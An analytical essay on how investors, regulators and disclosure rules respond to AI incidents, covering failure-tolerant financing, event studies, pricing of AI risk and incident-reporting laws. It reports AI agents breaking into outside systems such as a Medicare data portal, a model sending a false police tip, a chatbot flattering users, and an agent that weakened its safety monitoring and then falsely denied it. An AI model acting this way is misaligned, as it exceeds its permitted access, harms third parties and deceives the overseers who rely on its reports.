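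Nobody outside the companies has data on how long they spend testing their models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power, but not testing time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. A developer could do that without slowing down or waiting for its rivals to agree.

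## How investors respond to visible failures

Outsiders seldom learn how long a developer tested a model, but they often hear when it misbehaves. If venture funds care mainly about a few huge successes, they will probably keep backing a fast-growing developer after such an incident. An investor who tolerates failure may be accepting that an experiment lost money or that a product hurt someone. Economists have good reasons to recommend the first kind of tolerance, and they have studied it much more than the second.

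### Tolerating a failed experiment

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models someone who can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do no work. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the conventional one.

Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new one has a 35 percent chance of working every time, and otherwise it never works. The expected number of successes over two years is:

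- conventional method in both years: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- new method first, then the conventional one if it fails: 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025

Trying the new method is slightly better. Now suppose that investors dismiss anyone who fails in the first year:

- conventional method: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- new method: 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70

A founder who earns the same amount for each success will now avoid the new method. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing extra for an early success and rewards success that lasts. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may pay for an early failure, because failing suggests that the founder tried it. The threat of dismissal discourages idling, but it also discourages exploring.

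The investor also has to commit to the contract in advance. In some versions of the model, no series of short contracts can motivate exploration. Staged financing makes this commitment difficult because investors can stop paying after each round. Safety research needs patience too, since a team may spend years on methods that fail. OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose ordinary computing budget was reviewed every quarter, had little of the security that Manso recommends.

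Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, measured a venture firm's patience by how long it had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Among venture-backed companies that had listed on the stock market, those with more patient investors produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Patience mattered most for companies that faced a high risk of failure. They found that the result did not come merely from patient investors choosing more promising startups. Their sample leaves out companies that never listed, and some investors who waited a long time may simply have been slow to admit a mistake.

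In both works, failure means a poor result for a founder and an investor who chose to take the risk. People injured by a product did not choose that risk, and the developer could often have found the fault by testing. An investor can fund a second attempt after a failed training run and, without being inconsistent, refuse to fund a developer that skipped its safety tests.

### Money raised after AI incidents

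Three AI developers have raised money soon after well-known incidents or lawsuits.

| Incident | Date | Next financing or price | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic messages | July 2025 | SpaceX reportedly agreed within days to invest $2 billion | Apologised and changed Grok's instructions |
| A family sued OpenAI over a teenager's death | August 2025 | Staff sold shares in October at a $500 billion valuation, up from $300 billion in March | Added parental controls |
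| Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | December 2025 and January 2026 | xAI raised $20 billion in January, reportedly at $230 billion | Restricted image editing |
| OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including an Australian Medicare data portal | June and July 2026 | A round in November at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in August | Paused training and expanded monitoring |
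| Eight states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to users | October 2026 | The same November round | Defended its protections for young users |
| Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites | October 2026 | Shares sold in November at $83 each | Suspended live internet access for internal tests |

The incidents clearly didn't shut these developers out of the market, just as accusations of fraud don't seem to stop founders from starting new venture-backed companies. But that doesn't mean investors were indifferent. The cost of an incident to shareholders is:

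price without the incident − price investors actually paid

Nobody can observe what a company would have been worth without a failure. If OpenAI would have been worth $1.4 trillion in November without its agents' failures or any state lawsuit, then its shareholders lost $150 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, even though that valuation was 47 percent higher than in August. OpenAI had hoped for $1.5 trillion. The shortfall might reflect the incidents, doubts about its heavy spending or an ambitious asking price.

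Some of the prices in the table also predate the incidents. In early August 2025, weeks before the family sued, news outlets reported the $500 billion price of OpenAI's staff share sale. They reported the $230 billion price for xAI in November 2025, before the image scandal. Investors who had already agreed to a price could have withdrawn, but most would need a very good reason.

xAI's other deals say little about what independent investors thought, because Elon Musk controlled both sides. SpaceX put money into xAI after the first Grok scandal and bought the whole company soon after the second.

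Anthropic's listing is a better test because buyers could read about the incidents before they ordered shares. The company priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70–78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). That price valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), compared with $965 billion in May. However, Anthropic published the range after it had disclosed the incidents, so its banks could already have allowed for any damage. The final price shows that demand was stronger than the banks expected, but it might have been higher still without the incidents.

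Investors may also have expected incidents like these when they bought shares. In that case, the news would barely change the price, although the expected harm might have lowered it from the start.

### How share prices react

Listed companies allow a better comparison because their shares trade every day. In an event study, researchers estimate how a share would normally have moved, usually from its past relationship with the wider market, and subtract that from how it actually moved:

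abnormal return = actual return − expected return

They then add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the event. If a share falls by 3 percent while the market's movement suggests a 1 percent rise, its abnormal return is −4 percent.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value on average, and the losses were larger at small companies and after more recent failures. Inaccurate results hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. Investors therefore seem to care more about whether a product works than whether it is safe, which makes sense if they are thinking mainly about sales.

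Google's experience in February 2023 fits that ranking. An advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The mistake injured nobody, but it suggested that Google was falling behind OpenAI and Microsoft.

Estimates of these losses vary widely. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average abnormal loss of 21.04 percent at five American financial companies, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 percent over three days. With only five companies, a sharp fall at one could dominate the average. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, report that most earlier research on corporate scandals found losses of about 1–2 percent.

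Méndez-Suárez and colleagues studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 under Europe's data-protection law, looking at the period from five trading days before each announcement to five days after. They argue that some companies come to treat fines as the price of breaking the rules and keep breaking them. Meta and its subsidiaries appear four times in the sample. The largest fine, €746 million for Amazon, was less than 0.1% of the company's market value. But many of the fines were for how telecoms companies and banks handled personal data, so they are only loosely comparable to cases where an AI model causes harm.

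Even a 1 percent fall from the listing price would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $15 billion. If the fall were lasting and a $100 million safety programme had a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing it, the programme would be worth about $150 million to them. A shareholder who expected the price to recover within a week would have much less reason to pay for it.

Event studies can also mislead when one company's bad news moves its rivals' shares. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news at Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD will rise too, and Intel's fall will look worse by comparison. The opposite error is likely after an AI disaster that frightens investors away from the whole industry. If the developer's shares fall by 8 percent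 and its rivals' by 6 percent, the estimated effect could be only 2 percent.

### Pricing the risk before anything happens

Investors can punish carelessness before an incident by paying less for careless companies. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this effect in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, which made investors more aware of AI's abilities and risks. They compared companies by their ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance practices. After accounting for how much each company stood to gain from AI, they found that companies with low scores did 4 percentage points worse than those with high scores.

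The gap was wider among companies with more exposure to AI and was most closely linked to privacy and data security scores. Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for low-scoring companies, but the price of insurance against a crash in those companies' shares rose. This suggests investors feared a rare disaster more than a gradual loss of business.

In Ceccarelli and Wang's model, the chance of a harmful incident is:

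baseline risk + *η* × AI use × (1 − quality)²

Quality measures how well a company manages social risks, from 0 to 1, and *η* sets how strongly poor management raises the danger. Improving quality from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the squared term by 0.28, while improving it from 0.8 to 1 cuts it by only 0.04. The share prices followed a similar pattern. The worst fifth of companies did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, but the better ones differed little. If investors treat AI developers the same way, they will penalise a reckless developer but give a fairly careful one little reward for becoming more careful.

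That condition may not hold, because Ceccarelli and Wang left technology companies out of their sample. The penalty also didn't make careless companies bad investments afterwards. Buying low-scoring companies that used a lot of AI and betting against high-scoring ones would have earned about 55 percent in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see this return as the reward for bearing extra risk, which investors collect as long as the disaster doesn't happen.

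### What gets developers to change

Customers can get a fault fixed within days if it annoys them. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. People complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users missed the older model's warmth, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Customers can therefore push a developer away from safety as well as towards it. Some customers will also overlook a scandal. Less than a week after Grok posted antisemitic messages, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, though officials had presumably arranged it earlier.

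Regulators got a faster response from xAI. In January 2026 it first limited Grok's image tools to paying users, which reduced the abuse but also gave people a reason to subscribe. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. Within days the company stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the British regulator Ofcom can fine an online service up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

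Allmendinger and colleagues attribute several other changes to regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

AI companies often face pressure from several directions at once. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after a family sued it in August 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then demanded information about testing, monitoring and safeguards from seven chatbot developers, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* recounts, and OpenAI launched the controls later that month. Character.AI, a venture-backed chatbot company, faced lawsuits and the FTC's questions before it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations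 in November 2025. It lost users as a result, which investors in a growing company would not normally welcome.

It is too early to judge the actions that American authorities took in October 2026. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, and Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models. The eight states' case against OpenAI is less than two months old.

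Employees often know about a problem first, and they can make it hard to ignore. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this condition days after *Vox* revealed it and current and former staff objected. Employees are in a weaker position when a company can dismiss them for speaking out. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, the researchers said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, while OpenAI said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns.

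No investor is publicly known to have made new funding conditional on a safety change after any of the incidents in the table. Investors may have asked for changes in private. They can also influence companies just by reading about their safety records. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after listed owners had to include safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public elsewhere, so the improvement probably came from putting them in front of shareholders.

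### When a high valuation rewards silence

If investors did react strongly to incidents, developers would have more reason to prevent them and also more reason to hide them. A company that cares only about its own value will stay silent if

*L* > *q* × (*L* + *P*)

where *L* is the loss from disclosing an incident now, *q* is the chance that someone else reveals it, and *P* is the extra penalty for having hidden it. Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $10 billion in market value. If there is a 30 percent chance that the secret will come out, the extra penalty has to exceed $23 billion to make honesty pay. If the chance is 90 percent, a penalty of just over $1.1 billion is enough.

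Yahoo's data breaches show how small the penalty can be. The company learned in 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but it told the public only in September 2016, after agreeing to sell its main business to Verizon. Verizon then took $350 million off the price because of that breach and a larger one. The SEC later fined Yahoo's successor $35 million for the delay, and settlements with users and shareholders cost almost $200 million more.

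AI companies rarely tell investors about AI incidents they are involved in. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents. In half the cases, they had not warned of that type of risk either before the incident or in their next filing. Warnings have become more common, and by the first half of 2026 the share of incidents without one had fallen to 26 percent. But companies almost never warned about harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, which give few people grounds to sue. Companies can lawfully leave out incidents too small to matter to investors.

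These figures exclude most private developers. OpenAI, which doesn't yet file public reports with the SEC, was involved in more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Incident databases also depend on news coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) warns that they are not a complete count of the problems organisations fix privately.

The people affected by two of the 2026 incidents didn't learn of them for months. An OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Information Age*. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". These delays don't prove that either company was protecting its valuation, since a developer running huge numbers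 of automated tests may not notice what one agent did. Both companies also disclosed the incidents before they next sold shares to outside investors, though Anthropic risked lawsuits if it omitted such incidents from its listing documents.

Openness may also hurt companies less than managers fear. Tianqi Jiang and colleagues, whom Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that risk. By publishing 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, OpenAI may similarly have made the next one less shocking to investors.

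### The duty to report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an immediate risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a general deadline of 72 hours after discovery.

Fines in both states reach $1 million for a first violation, which is trivial compared with a possible loss of billions in market value. The laws are more likely to work by making secrets harder to keep. California protects employees who report serious dangers, which raises *q* in the formula above, and developers now break the law if they hide an incident.

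California also keeps incident reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymous summaries. A developer can therefore tell the state about an incident without frightening investors, which removes one reason to hide it. But investors and customers can't use the reports to identify and reward safer rivals.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the SEC define which AI incidents are important enough to report to investors, drawing on its 2023 rule for cyberattacks. That rule gives a listed company four business days to disclose an attack once it decides that investors would consider the attack important. The weakness of this test is that it depends on company size, so a growing developer can have increasingly serious incidents without having to tell shareholders. A $1 billion loss would be vital news at a startup worth $5 billion,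 but it is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's value at listing.

California's definition has different gaps. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so the Medicare breach might not have qualified. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. In October, OpenAI described an agent that weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. That incident would count only if it showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

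*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, including events that could have caused harm but didn't. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of such near misses, and the American system protects pilots from some penalties if they report their own mistakes. A similar rule for AI would have covered both the Medicare breach and the false police tip, and developers would have had less to lose by reporting them promptly.
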